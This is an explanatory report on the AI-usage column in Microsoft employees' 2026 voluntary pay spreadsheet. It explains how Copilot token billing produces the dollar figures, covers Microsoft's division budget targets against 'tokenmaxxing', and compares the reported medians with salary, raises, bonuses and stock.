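# The "AI $ Usage Per Month" column in Microsoft employees' 2026 pay spreadsheet

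## The Microsoft pay spreadsheet and its new AI column

In August 2026 Business Insider reported on an unofficial spreadsheet in which Microsoft employees voluntarily and anonymously share their pay. Most of its columns cover standard items such as base salary, raise, cash bonus and stock. In 2026 it also had a column headed "AI $ Usage Per Month", for the dollar value of the AI tools each person had recently used. When it leaked, the spreadsheet held almost 600 entries from employees in the United States, and about 350 of them included an AI usage figure, according to *微软员工自曝AI账单* (2026), an account of the story on the Chinese financial portal Eastmoney.

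Microsoft had about 223,000 employees at the end of June 2026, so those 350 people are roughly 0.16% of the company. The US workforce is a fairer comparison because the entries come from the United States. Quartz (2026) put that workforce at 125,000 as of June 2025, so about one US employee in 360 filled in the column.

Other outlets picked the story up within days. Their accounts all go back to a single Business Insider report, so their agreement on the counts is not independent confirmation. InternetUA's *Працівник Microsoft витратив 28 тисяч доларів на використання ШІ за місяць* (2026), from a Ukrainian news site, links directly to Business Insider and matches Eastmoney on the number of entries and the period the figures cover. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* credits the figures to Gadget Review, a consumer-technology site, rather than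 to Business Insider. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month*, uses the same Gadget Review article but traces the spreadsheet back to Business Insider. People Matters' *Internal Microsoft compensation data leaked, offering rare look into employee pay* calls the document a "leaked internal compensation database", which suggests a payroll record, but also describes the entries as voluntary submissions.

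Gadget Review's version has a more serious problem. The summary in Edison's *One Microsoft Employee Spent $28,000 on AI in 28 Days* presents Microsoft's tracking of AI spending as a response to one employee's large bill. That order of events cannot be right, because employees took the figures they entered in the spreadsheet from a tracking tool Microsoft had already given them.

### Why employees keep the spreadsheet

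According to Eastmoney, employees share these numbers to make pay more transparent, and Microsoft's own explanations give them some reason to. In 2023 the company froze salaries and cut its budget for bonuses and stock. In leaked guidance, it then told managers not to cite the budget when an employee asked about a disappointing result, but to stress that the employee's own "impact" determines rewards (Royle, 2023, *Leaked Microsoft memo tells managers not to use budget cuts*). An employee who hears this cannot tell whether a small raise reflects their work or a bad year for everyone. Comparing it with a few hundred colleagues' results, sorted by seniority and team, can help them find out.

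Microsoft employees were sharing their pay in a spreadsheet before the AI column was added. The 2024 edition had more than 500 entries. Benzinga's *Microsoft's New AI Org Engineers Get Paid The Highest* described hundreds of employees sharing pay and promotion details after that year's performance reviews, most of whom had only just learned their new pay. In 2025 the count passed 850, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Employee Salaries Leak, Revealing Wide Pay Gaps Across Levels and Teams*, although the analysis of that edition covered only 350 entries. About 350 people also filled in the AI column a year later, but the match is a coincidence. The 2026 count of under 600 dates from the moment of the leak, in the same month that employees normally get their results, and more of them may have added theirs afterwards, so the drop from 850 doesn't show that interest fell.

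By the summer of 2026, some employees also had a new grievance about a survey question on pay. Microsoft runs a staff survey called Employee Signals twice a year. In the latest one, 71% of employees responded, leaving nearly 265,000 comments, and the main "Thriving" score rose three points to 79, according to HR Grapevine's *Microsoft employees report stronger engagement but weaker manager support* (2026). Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, acknowledged in her memo on the results that many employees had written of "uncertainty and pressure". In a separate annual survey about managers, the score for giving clear feedback fell four points to 79, and the score for coaching people through daily challenges fell five points to 76.

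The main report omitted a question Microsoft had asked employees for years, whether they were getting a "good deal at Microsoft", meaning a reasonable balance between what they contributed and what they received. TNW's *Microsoft dropped the one survey question its employees actually cared about* reported that a post on an internal message board asking whether Microsoft had removed the question, and why, drew more than 200 thumbs-up reactions. Employees noticed that a question about confidence in the company's leadership was also missing. An employee with the title "Head of Employee Listening" replied that Microsoft had removed neither question and that both now appeared in other surveys, which go to subsets of employees, "so we can cover more topics without increasing survey length". Microsoft confirmed the reply.

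If the reply is accurate, "dropped" is too strong a word for what happened to the question. But the reply doesn't fully answer the complaint, because employees had lost a headline score that they could all see and compare with earlier years. The score had also had some influence. In 2022, after low and declining results on that question, Microsoft announced company-wide raises and larger stock awards.

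TNW's *Microsoft employees built their own pay spreadsheet, and it shows two companies* linked the spreadsheet to the survey dispute, arguing that such pay data tends to appear when employees stop trusting official channels. This is a plausible description of the mood in 2026, but it cannot explain the spreadsheet's origin, because the spreadsheet already had more than 850 entries the year before the dispute.

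### How Microsoft sets pay

The spreadsheet is written for people who already know how a Microsoft pay package works. Each job has a numbered level that reflects seniority, and the pay range depends on the level and the location. The entry levels for engineers are 57 to 59. Senior engineers start at 63, principal engineers at 65 and partners at 68, and "distinguished" engineers are at 70, according to *Microsoft's Leaked Pay Data* (Jackson, 2025). Microsoft uses one set of pay ranges in Redmond, Washington, where it has its headquarters, and a higher set to attract people from more expensive cities such as San Francisco. A promotion moves an employee to a higher level and pay range.

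Levels are supposed to make jobs comparable across Microsoft, so that a level 65 in one division corresponds to a level 65 in another. TNW argued from the 2026 spreadsheet that levels no longer do this well, because people who work on generative AI receive much more stock than colleagues at the same level elsewhere. This complicates comparisons of AI use with pay, since an employee's division can be as good an indicator of their rewards as their level.

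Within a level, an employee's pay has several parts:

| Part of pay | What it is |
|---|---|
| Base pay | The yearly salary |
| Merit raise | A percentage increase in base pay after the performance review |
| Cash bonus | A yearly payment, which depends on the employee's bonus rating |
| Stock award | Company shares that become the employee's property over several years |

A merit raise carries forward because the next year's increase builds on it, while a bonus has to be earned again each year. The bonus rating is the review result on which the bonus is based, which Microsoft expresses as a percentage. Under rules from 2025, an employee with a result of 0% or 60% cannot transfer to another job inside the company, TechCentral.ie reported.

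Employees receive stock more slowly. According to SHRM, the American professional association for human resources, Microsoft's current form of stock award dates from 2003, when the share price had stabilised and the company replaced stock options with restricted stock. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it is worth little if the share price stays flat. Restricted stock is actual shares that the employee receives in instalments. Someone who leaves early normally gives up the remaining instalments, so the award encourages employees to stay as well as perform.

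In April 2026 Microsoft stopped requiring managers to tie stock awards to cash bonuses and cut the number of pay options at the annual review from nine to five, according to HCAMag's *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce*. (Quartz calls the options "manager tiers", which suggests layers of management, but HCAMag's version makes more sense because the passage is about pay.) According to Quartz, the purpose was to let managers award stock for a strong long-term record and not only for one good review cycle. If the change applied to that summer's reviews, a modest bonus beside a large stock award in the 2026 spreadsheet is not necessarily an error.

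Microsoft also grants extra stock during the year, outside the annual review, usually to keep someone a competitor might hire. TNW pointed out that these grants follow the job market more than performance. An employee's total stock is therefore a poor guide to what a manager thought of the year's work, and the bonus rating and merit raise are better ones.

Microsoft's financial year ends on June 30, according to its annual report to the US securities regulator, *Form 10-K* (2026). Performance reviews cover the same twelve months. Under the 2023 guidance, managers were to discuss an employee's impact over "the past fiscal year". According to Royle, reviews usually begin in April, employees learn in August how their performance affects their pay, and they receive the money from September. Employees fill in the spreadsheet in August because they then have pay results to enter.

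### What the AI column records

Microsoft has been giving staff an internal tool that shows their AI use and its cost, and some employees chose to copy the dollar amount into the spreadsheet's new column. A company spokesperson said the tool was still in early testing. Nobody checks the copied amounts, so a one-digit error would look the same as heavy use. TechRadar acknowledged that the largest entry might be a mistake.

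The column covers the last 28 days, despite the words "Per Month" in its heading. A year contains thirteen such periods, so multiplying an entry by twelve underestimates the yearly cost by about 8%, even if the employee's use never changes.

The timing of those 28 days matters more. An employee who learned their rewards in August 2026 and filled in the whole row then would have entered AI use from July and August, while the rewards were for work done up to the end of June. If the usual timetable held, the two periods do not overlap. The AI usage figure can still be informative about the earlier period, to the extent that heavy users in July were already heavy users in March. But new tools and new instructions can change how much AI a person uses within weeks, and the column does not record what anyone used during the year under review.

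About 250 of the people who entered their pay left the AI column blank. Some may have had no access to a tool in early testing, some may have used no AI, and others may have preferred not to say. The spreadsheet gives no way to separate these cases, which would bias the overall picture in different ways. The spreadsheet as a whole also has self-selection bias. As TNW noted, people with unusually good or bad results have more reason to take part than people in the middle.

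The press summarised the column mostly by its median, the value with half of the entries below it and half above. If five employees enter $10, $20, $30, $40 and $5,000, the median is $30, while the ordinary average is $1,020, which is far from what any of them entered. The median is therefore the sensible choice for data with a few enormous entries. Landymore called it "company-wide", but a median from 350 volunteers cannot be taken as the figure for all 223,000 employees.

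The figure is what an employee's use of AI at work costs Microsoft, and the employee neither pays nor receives it. Several outlets also misunderstood this. TNW's *Microsoft staff are burning a median $300 a month on AI* (2026) said employees spent the money "on themselves". Ynetnews' *$28,000 per employee in 28 days* wrote of "how much money they were spending". *Сотрудники Microsoft тратят на ИИ в среднем $300 в месяц* (2026), from the Russian marketing-news site Sostav, reported that Microsoft had begun to count its workers' personal expenses on AI tools.

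The dollar amount is based on a count of tokens, the units of text that an AI model reads or writes. A token is often a short word or a fragment of a longer one. AI companies charge by the token, so a long document costs more to process than a brief question, and a program that works through thousands of files for an employee costs far more than either. Jay Parikh, who runs Microsoft's CoreAI division, treated this as a company expense in a memo to staff in early August. Landymore quoted him as writing that Microsoft would manage "token spend" as it manages "every other critical resource". The column puts this operating cost in the same row as an employee's salary and stock, but the cost is not part of their pay.

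## How Microsoft prices, tracks and budgets its employees' AI use

Microsoft has not published how the AI usage figure is calculated. The closest public guide is the price list for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. In 2026 Microsoft moved many of its engineers onto Copilot and centered its internal AI spending guidance on it, so Copilot probably accounts for much of the amounts in the spreadsheet.

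### From tokens to dollars

GitHub sets separate prices for the text an engineer sends to a model (input tokens), the text the model generates (output tokens) and earlier text that the model reuses (cached tokens). In its basic form, the cost of a task is:

cost = input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

For Anthropic's models, and for OpenAI's from GPT-5.6 onwards, GitHub adds a fourth charge, for cache writes, which store text for the model to reuse. GitHub lists every price per million tokens in *How model pricing works* and converts the total into AI credits worth one cent each.

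Coding agents use many cached tokens. A coding agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, changing code and running tests. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the agent sends the whole history of the task with every request. The model has already processed most of that history, and GitHub charges for that part at the cached price, which for most models is a tenth of the input price or less.

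Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find and fix a fault in a large program, and the agent makes 40 requests. Each request adds about 5,000 tokens to the stored history, which grows to 200,000 tokens. The history averages about 100,000 tokens over the session, so the model rereads roughly 40 × 100,000 = 4 million cached tokens. The agent also sends 100,000 tokens of other text that it does not store, and the model writes 50,000 tokens. These counts are illustrative, but the prices are the ones GitHub listed in late November 2026. With GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the costs of new input, cache writes, cached input and output are, in that order:

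(0.1 × $4.00) + (0.2 × $5.00) + (4 × $0.40) + (0.05 × $20.00) = $4.00

That is 400 AI credits. Other models turn the same token counts into very different amounts:

| Model | New input | Cache writes | Cached input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.02 | $0.05 | $0.08 | $0.06 | $0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.40 | $1.00 | $1.60 | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.80 | $2.00 | $0.80 | $2.00 | $5.60 |
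| GPT-6 Astra | $1.00 | $2.50 | $4.00 | $2.50 | $10.00 |

At these prices, an engineer who ran a hundred such sessions in 28 days would have an AI usage figure of $21 with Luna, $400 with Sol and $1,000 with Astra. Actual figures wouldn't follow these ratios exactly, because a stronger model might finish in fewer steps and a weaker one might fail and have to start again. Still, a reader can't tell from the column alone whether $1,000 reflects heavy use or an expensive model.

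Input and output prices alone don't predict the bill well. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, has twice the input and output prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the session costs only 40% more because its cached text is half the price. GitHub still lists an older version, Claude Fable 5, with which the same session would cost $10.00. Switching from the old version to the new one would cut an engineer's AI usage figure by 44% for the same work, which makes figures from different months hard to compare.

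Long sessions are disproportionately expensive. If the agent made 80 requests instead of 40, the history would grow twice as long and the model would process it twice as often. The session with GPT-5.6 Sol would cost $11.20, almost three times as much, even at the ordinary rate. Above 272,000 input tokens, GitHub also doubles Sol's input prices and raises its output price by half.

Chat costs almost nothing by comparison. GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals* says a quick question to a lightweight model costs a fraction of a credit. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a question and context totaling 2,000 tokens, plus a 500-token answer, cost a tenth of a cent, so the $4 agent session costs as much as 4,000 such questions. An employee who uses a chatbot all day could therefore have a smaller AI usage figure than a colleague who runs a single agent session.

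### Copilot's new billing

Until June 2026, GitHub billed Copilot use by "premium requests" rather than tokens, and a quick chat question could cost the customer the same as an agent session lasting several hours. This made sense when Copilot mostly suggested the next few lines of code. GitHub (2026) said when it announced the new billing that long agent sessions were becoming the default way to use Copilot, that it had absorbed much of the extra cost, and that the old model was "no longer sustainable".

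Prices per token have fallen by roughly 98% since late 2022, but companies' AI bills have tripled because agents use far more tokens per task, according to TNW's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets*.

Under the new system, subscription prices stay the same, and each subscription includes AI credits equal to its price. A company pays $19 a month for each Copilot Business user and $39 for each Copilot Enterprise user. An Enterprise user's credits would cover nine of the $4 sessions above, or three of the $10 ones. To ease the transition, GitHub raised the allowances for existing business customers to $30 and $70 for June, July and August. Companies can pool unused credits, so heavy users can run agents on credits that light users don't need.

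When the pool runs out, the company can keep paying at the published rates or stop further use. Administrators can set budgets for the whole company, a department (which GitHub calls a cost center) or one person. GitHub (2026) launched the individual budget controls on June 1 and confirmed that the new billing was live for all users.

GitHub designed these rules for its customers, and because Microsoft owns GitHub, the two may settle their accounts differently. But the new billing required GitHub to record how many tokens each user used with each model and what they cost. An employer with those records can easily show each employee a dollar amount. Under the old system, an employee could have learned very little about cost from a count of premium requests.

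### What Microsoft has not said about the tracking tool

Microsoft has not said which products the tracking tool covers. GitHub Copilot is very likely one of them, because the internal guidelines for using Copilot mention individual tracking. It is less clear how the tool treats Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in programs such as Word and Outlook, which costs customers a fixed $30 a month per person, according to TNW. The tool might leave it out, add a flat $30 or estimate its tokens. If the tool leaves out Microsoft 365 Copilot, a salesperson who relies on it for every email could have an AI usage figure near zero.

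Even within GitHub Copilot, some use may not appear. GitHub does not charge credits for code completions, the suggestions Copilot offers as a programmer types. A tool that adds up credits would therefore miss them, even if an engineer accepts hundreds a day.

It is also unclear whether the tool uses the list prices that customers pay or Microsoft's internal costs. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centers, so its cost for a session with GPT-5.6 may be well below $4, but it has to pay Anthropic for the use of Anthropic's models. Reducing every price by the same percentage would lower all the figures without changing how employees rank, while discounting only OpenAI's models could change the ranking. At list prices, the session costs $10.00 with GPT-6 Astra and $5.60 with Claude Fable 5.2, but halving only OpenAI's prices would make Astra cheaper, at $5.00.

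The tool may or may not subtract the credits that come with a subscription. If it shows only charges beyond those credits, it could show zero for an employee who used up to $70 of AI in July.

Some AI use is also hard to assign to one employee. Copilot can review a colleague's code, which GitHub estimates costs an average of about $0.25 for a light review and $10 for the most thorough one. If Copilot wrote the code, GitHub first tries to charge the human co-author, and bills the organization if it cannot. It also bills the organization when another automated program requests the review. If Microsoft's tool follows the same rules, employees' AI usage figures include some reviews that ran automatically on their code but leave out reviews billed to the organization.

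Microsoft said the tool was in early testing, which suggests that the answers could change. They could also differ between two employees who copied their figures a few weeks apart.

### The spring of 2026

Microsoft's leaders were questioning the company's token use well before the spreadsheet leaked. At a Morgan Stanley conference in early March, chief executive Satya Nadella said he had been looking at "why are we spending so many tokens on all this?", according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* (2026). At the time, he expected developers to save tokens by having models hand tasks such as calculations and database searches to ordinary software, which can do them without generating pages of text.

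In May, Microsoft began withdrawing Claude Code, a popular coding agent from Anthropic that it had opened to thousands of developers, project managers and designers about six months earlier. *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) cited a report by The Verge that the company was cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences and moving engineers to GitHub Copilot CLI, Copilot's command-line version. TNW reported that the cancellations were in the Experiences and Devices group. Staff had until June 30 to stop using Claude Code.

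Several outlets noted that June 30 is also the last day of Microsoft's financial year and inferred that the company wanted to save money. Angelo likewise attributed the decision to how heavily employees were using the tool. Microsoft did not comment. Cost is a plausible reason, but Microsoft also sells a direct competitor to Claude Code, and its engineers' preference for Anthropic's product was awkward regardless of cost. The decision did not end Microsoft's business with Anthropic, which includes an investment of up to $5 billion.

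After the withdrawal, engineers could keep using Anthropic's Claude models by switching to GitHub Copilot, but GitHub would now record the tokens. The withdrawal may therefore have made the AI usage figure more complete, because use that was previously under a separate Anthropic licence moved to a product whose costs Microsoft could attribute to each person.

In June, a host of the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* asked Nadella how much tokenmaxxing went on at Microsoft, and he answered "a lot". Tokenmaxxing is the practice of using as many tokens as possible, often to look like a heavy AI user. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI tokenmaxxing is costly* quoted him as saying, "I'm a tokenmaxxer too, it's addictive." He announced no limits, but he asked employees to match the model to the job and not "use frontier models for non-frontier problems". Frontier models are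 among the most capable and are usually the most expensive. He recommended a Copilot setting that chooses a suitable model automatically.

In *微软叫停Tokenmaxxing！预算卡死，超限自负*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, 听雨 (2026) summarised Nadella's position as being that the marginal gain in productivity has to match the marginal cost of the tokens. In the example above, an engineer should choose the $10 session over the $4 one only if the better result is worth at least $6 more. This is hard to judge because the engineer knows the extra cost but has to guess the value of the result.

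### Parikh's email and the budget targets

On August 4, 2026, 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* revealed a memo on token spending that Jay Parikh, a Microsoft executive vice president, had emailed to staff. The headline quotes Parikh, who also wrote that he wanted employees to focus on results for customers and the business, and that Microsoft was updating its internal guidance to get more value from its token spending. ITPro's *Microsoft has joined the growing list of companies cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’* misprinted "not" as "now" in the quote, reversing its meaning. Microsoft declined to comment when ITPro asked whether the report was true.

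The email made GPT-5.6 the default model for internal use because it was cheaper. It also linked to updated guidelines for using Copilot, which TechRadar's *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* described. Starting in July 2026, each Microsoft division had an "AI token budget target", and employees could track their own spending. The guidelines gave no target amount, but they included the benchmark that many engineers were spending between hundreds of dollars and a few thousand dollars a month.

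The guidelines' phrase "no target spend value being shared at this time" is ambiguous. It comes directly before the range for engineers, which suggests that it means an amount for each person, but QbitAI's article took it to mean that Microsoft had not disclosed the divisions' targets. On either reading, individual engineers had no number to stay under. They had a description of what other engineers spent, and an engineer who saw $150 in the tracking tool might reasonably have wondered whether that was too little.

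Parikh anticipated that employees might think Microsoft now wanted them to use less AI. He wrote that the company still meant to be "AI-first" and was "not optimizing for fewer tokens" but for "more impact per token". Employees had reason to need this reassurance, because a 2025 memo on AI use in performance reviews and an internal token leaderboard had both suggested that Microsoft wanted them to use more AI.

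Impact per token is hard to measure because Microsoft can count tokens exactly and convert them into dollars, but has no comparable number for impact. An employee who looks at the tracking tool sees only the cost, and the sure ways to lower it are to use less AI or a cheaper model. The new default model makes each token cheaper, which improves impact per dollar if the results are just as good, but doesn't directly affect impact per token.

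The saving also depends on which version of GPT-5.6 Microsoft chose. GitHub sells three, and at November prices the example session costs $4.00 with Sol, $2.10 with Terra and $0.21 with Luna. Edison named Sol, the most expensive. If that is right, the default saved money compared with models such as Claude Fable 5, but not for engineers who had already chosen a small model.

### A target or a cap

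Several outlets described the new rules as stricter than they were. TNW wrote that every division "now has an AI token spending cap". ITPro opened by saying that Microsoft was imposing limits on staff, but later referred to "budget targets". The loose wording goes back to 404 Media, which used the phrase "budget limits" beneath its headline. QbitAI went furthest, with a headline saying that anyone who went over the limit would bear the consequences, but its article mentions no such rule.

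The guidelines use the word "target", which is less strict than a cap. A division that misses a target can keep working, but its managers have to explain the overspending. With a cap, an engineer may lose the agent in the middle of a task. In GitHub's billing controls, for example, an administrator can enter an amount and switch on a setting that stops further use once spending reaches it. Uber introduced a cap of this general kind, at $1,500 a month for each employee, after using up its annual AI budget within months, according to ITPro.

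A target can still change behavior, because it gives the manager responsible for it a reason to find out who is spending the most, and the tracking tool helps with that. According to QbitAI's article, Microsoft also reserved the right to add restrictions later, depending on what its monitoring found. But the facts published as of August showed only that each division had a target, and no outlet described a penalty for missing it.

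The anonymous employee who gave 404 Media the email was harsher, calling the budgets "the ultimate admission" that Microsoft could not afford unlimited use of AI by its own staff. An employee quoted by QbitAI asked how ordinary companies were supposed to pay for these services if the company that hosts them had to worry about the bill. That is a fair question for Microsoft's customers, but Microsoft probably didn't set the budgets because it was unable to pay. It had just reported quarterly revenue and profit above Wall Street's expectations. It may still object to paying $10 for a session when a $4 one would do, and it cannot sell the computing capacity that its own engineers use.

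### Which came first

Many readers first heard of Microsoft's budgets in stories about the spreadsheet, and those stories got the order of events wrong. TechRadar's August 27 headline said Microsoft was cracking down "after one worker spent $28,000 in 28 days". Edison's summary wrongly said this employee's bill had led to the tracking, and also blamed it for the token budgets and the new default model.

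The dates rule this out. The budget targets applied from July, and 404 Media published Parikh's email on August 4. The email doesn't refer to any single large bill. TNW didn't cover the spreadsheet until August 26. TechRadar's article says Parikh had made his remarks "previously", which contradicts its own headline. Landymore's August 30 article gives the right sequence except in its summary, which puts the $28,000 before the crackdown.

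The 28-day window gives another reason to doubt the story. An employee who filled in the column in August would have copied an amount that began to accumulate on July 4 at the earliest. The targets took effect at the beginning of July, so that spending cannot have caused them. Microsoft may well have noticed other heavy users during the spring, and they may have influenced the decision.

The spreadsheet entries come from the first weeks of the budget targets, and some employees would have read Parikh's email before they copied their figure. The entries therefore do not show how Microsoft employees used AI when nobody was monitoring the cost.

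### Tighter rules in the autumn

By October, Microsoft was doing more than setting targets for whole divisions. The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* reported that both companies were trying to reduce their employees' use of Anthropic's models. Earlier in the year, Microsoft executives had projected that the company would spend at least $1 billion annually on Anthropic's technology for internal use. That is about $370 a month for each of Microsoft's 223,000 employees on Anthropic's models alone.

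*微软将内部Claude 使用支出削减三分之一* (2026), a summary on the Chinese financial news site Sina Finance, says Microsoft asked employees to use less Claude and more of its own AI tools, and cut planned spending on Claude by more than a third. Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* also puts the cut at a third. Parikh and Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, told staff to choose coding models carefully, prefer models from companies other than Anthropic, and have team leaders monitor consumption. These accounts all depend on The Information's unnamed sources.

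According to the same report, some employees did have individual allowances. In the Cloud and AI division, which has more than 60,000 employees, each person could use $100,000 worth of AI models a month until the division recently lowered the amount to about $10,000 in most cases. BriefTea's *Meta and Microsoft cut employee use of Anthropic's Claude AI* calls this a "spending limit". The term seems justified here, although neither summary explains what happens to an employee who reaches the limit. An individual limit is compatible with August's guidelines, which didn't say how much an engineer was expected to spend. The $100,000 was the most an employee could use each month, not an amount they were expected to use.

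The 90% cut would affect few people. If all 60,000 employees used the full new allowance, the division would spend $7.2 billion a year, seven times what Microsoft had planned to spend on Anthropic across the whole company. Engineers who spend a few thousand dollars a month, the top of the range in the August guidelines, are still well below the limit. At $10 a session, an engineer would need a thousand sessions a month to reach it, or about 50 every working day, which is possible only with many agents running at once. If the $28,000 entry had come from this division, it would have been within the old allowance but almost three times the new one.

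However, 新浪财经 reported that some engineers complained they could no longer use models freely. The instructions to avoid Claude probably explain more of these complaints than the limit does, because they apply to engineers however much they spend.

In August, the guidelines told employees they could track their own spending. In October, a current employee said executives could now see each person's daily AI consumption and which models they used in GitHub Copilot. This is one person's account, and it is unclear whether executives use the same tracking tool as employees or a separate system. If the account is accurate, an executive can see whether an employee's $1,000 paid for 100 sessions with GPT-6 Astra or 250 with GPT-5.6 Sol, while colleagues who read the spreadsheet see only the total.

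## Reported AI spending beside salary, raises, bonuses and stock

Of the roughly 350 employees who filled in the AI column, half reported more than about $300 for the last 28 days and half reported less. At $4 for an agent session with GPT-5.6 Sol, $300 pays for 75 sessions, or almost four every working day. The medians for individual divisions ranged from $134 to $975:

| Division | Median, 28 days | Highest entry | Highest entry as a multiple of the median |
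|---|---|---|---|
| CoreAI | $975 | $16,000 | 16 |
| Security | $526 | $10,000 | 19 |
| Microsoft AI | $490 | not given | |
| Cloud and AI | $325 | $15,000 | 46 |
| Experiences and Devices | $250 | not given | |
| Azure | $241 | not given | |
| Customer and Partner Solutions | $134 | $28,000 | 209 |
| All entries | about $300 | $28,000 | 93 |

TechRadar and *Microsoft employees face scrutiny over AI spending* (Narayan, 2026) both list all seven division medians, which they took from Gadget Review. TNW, which credits Business Insider, gives the same medians for four divisions, but not for Cloud and AI, Experiences and Devices, or Azure. None of these outlets gives a highest entry for Microsoft AI, Experiences and Devices, or Azure.

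The divisions rank roughly as one would expect from the price of agents. CoreAI builds AI tools for software developers, and its engineers can run coding agents all day. Customer and Partner Solutions is mainly a sales organization, where an employee is more likely to want help with an email or a presentation, which costs very little. However, the labels may overlap, since Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform and some people who entered "Azure" may work in the same part of the company as people who entered "Cloud and AI".

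A division's median is a poor guide to what any one employee in it reported. Landymore noted that some employees reported only tens of dollars while others, sometimes in the same department, reported more than $10,000.

The $28,000 entry is 209 times the median of its own division, while the highest entry in CoreAI is only 16 times CoreAI's median. It equals $1,000 a day, weekends included, or 250 of the $4 sessions every day. Someone who leaves many agents running on an expensive model could reach that amount, and a sales organization may employ technical staff who build software for customers. A misplaced decimal point would explain the entry equally well, as the intended figure could have been $2,800 or $280, neither of which would have stood out.

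### Why the outlets reported a median

Narayan calls the division medians "averages", but the mean would be much higher. The $28,000 entry alone adds $80 to the mean of 350 entries. Together with the highest entries from CoreAI, Security, and Cloud and AI, it adds $197. If the employee who entered $28,000 meant to type $280, correcting the mistake would lower the mean by $79 and barely change the median.

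The median is therefore the better guide to what a typical respondent used, but not to what Microsoft pays, because a division's bill is the mean multiplied by the number of employees. No outlet published the mean, but the reported numbers set a minimum for it. If everyone in the lower half used no AI, and everyone in the upper half used $300 apart from the four people with the entries above, the mean would still be about $344. Many people in the lower half did use AI, and many in the upper half used far more than $300, so the real mean must be well above that. Multiplying the $300 median by the number of people in a division would therefore underestimate its spending, perhaps badly.

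The opposite mistake is to treat the highest entry as typical. Ynetnews put "$28,000 per employee in 28 days" in its headline, although its article describes a single extreme case. If all 223,000 Microsoft employees spent at that rate, they would use $6.2 billion of AI every four weeks.

### The pay columns

The press mostly published ranges for pay. The two fullest accounts, TNW's article on the pay columns and *أجور خيالية في مايكروسوفت.. تسريب يكشف رواتب تصل إلى 450 ألف دولار* (2026) in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, disagree in places.

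| Column | TNW, all entries | Al Bayan, by level | Al Bayan, Cloud and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $111,000 to $450,000 | $111,000 to $280,000 | up to $450,000 |
| Merit raise | 0% to 3.5% | 0% to 5% | not given |
| Cash bonus | $2,000 to $110,000 | up to about $110,000 | about $300,000 |
| Stock award | $10,000 to $1.4 million | up to $300,000 | up to about $1.4 million |

The reports probably disagree about bonuses because TNW's figures for base pay and stock include the extreme packages in Cloud and AI, while its bonus figure seems to cover only the ordinary levels. The disagreement about raises is harder to explain. TNW puts the highest raises at 3.5%, which it describes as at or below inflation for most people, while Al Bayan puts them at 5%. Both rely on Business Insider, so one of them has probably misread it or used a different part of the data.

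The base pay figures are more reliable. Both accounts give $111,000 for level 59, the lowest level for which they list a salary, and $280,000 for level 67, just below partner. A French article, *Des données salariales de Microsoft fuitent sur Internet*, reports the same level 59 figure and Cloud and AI maximums. The $450,000 salary probably belongs to someone at partner level or higher.

Pay also differed between divisions. Al Bayan reports base pay of $123,000 to $252,000 in Azure, with stock awards of up to $294,000. In Microsoft AI, base pay ran from $134,000 to $232,000 and stock awards reached $140,000. In Xbox, the maximums were about $218,000 and $65,000. TNW concluded from such differences that working on AI pays better at Microsoft. Xbox's lower maximums fit that conclusion, but Microsoft AI's fit it less well, since its highest salary and stock award were both below Azure's. A maximum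 can depend on one person, so one senior employee's decision to take part could have changed that order.

In November 2026 another number about Microsoft raises began to circulate. The Tamil newspaper Dinamani (2026) reported that 91% of Microsoft employees had received raises of 5% or less, and its headline did not mention India. Business Today's *91% of Microsoft India employees get 5% or less salary hikes* (2026) reports that the number comes from a survey of employees in India by Blind, a networking platform for workers, so it is unrelated to the American spreadsheet. It also implies that 9% received raises above 5%, which is further evidence that the data are separate, since neither account of the spreadsheet includes a raise above 5%. The survey therefore doesn't show whether the highest American raise was 3.5% or 5%.

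Azure's pay figures may also soon be out of date. The August entries reflect pay rules that the division's head, Arun Ulagaratchagan, changed in a memo to staff later in November. Business Today's *Bigger rewards, tougher reviews* (2026) connected the change with competition over AI.

### A year of AI use next to a year of pay

Because salaries are yearly, the table shows what some of the AI entries would come to over a full year, or about 13 windows of 28 days, if use stayed the same. It also compares those totals with base pay at levels 59 and 67.

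| AI usage figure | 28 days | Full year | Share of $111,000 | Share of $280,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and Partner Solutions median | $134 | $1,700 | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Median of all entries | $300 | $3,900 | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| CoreAI median | $975 | $12,700 | 11% | 4.5% |
| Highest entry in CoreAI | $16,000 | $209,000 | 188% | 74% |
| Highest entry of all | $28,000 | $365,000 | 329% | 130% |

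A 3.5% raise on $111,000 is $3,885, so a year of AI at the median rate costs about as much as that raise. With Al Bayan's 5%, the raise would be $5,550, still the same order of magnitude. But the match depends on using the lowest salary. At level 67, a 3.5% raise is worth $9,800, two and a half times the yearly AI cost. The raise also continues in later years, whereas Microsoft can reduce its AI spending in any month.

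AI spending of $3,900 is almost twice the smallest cash bonus and less than 4% of the largest. It is more than a third of the smallest stock award but only about 0.3% of the $1.4 million award. For people at the top of the range, AI spending is therefore very small relative to pay, unless they are also among the heaviest users.

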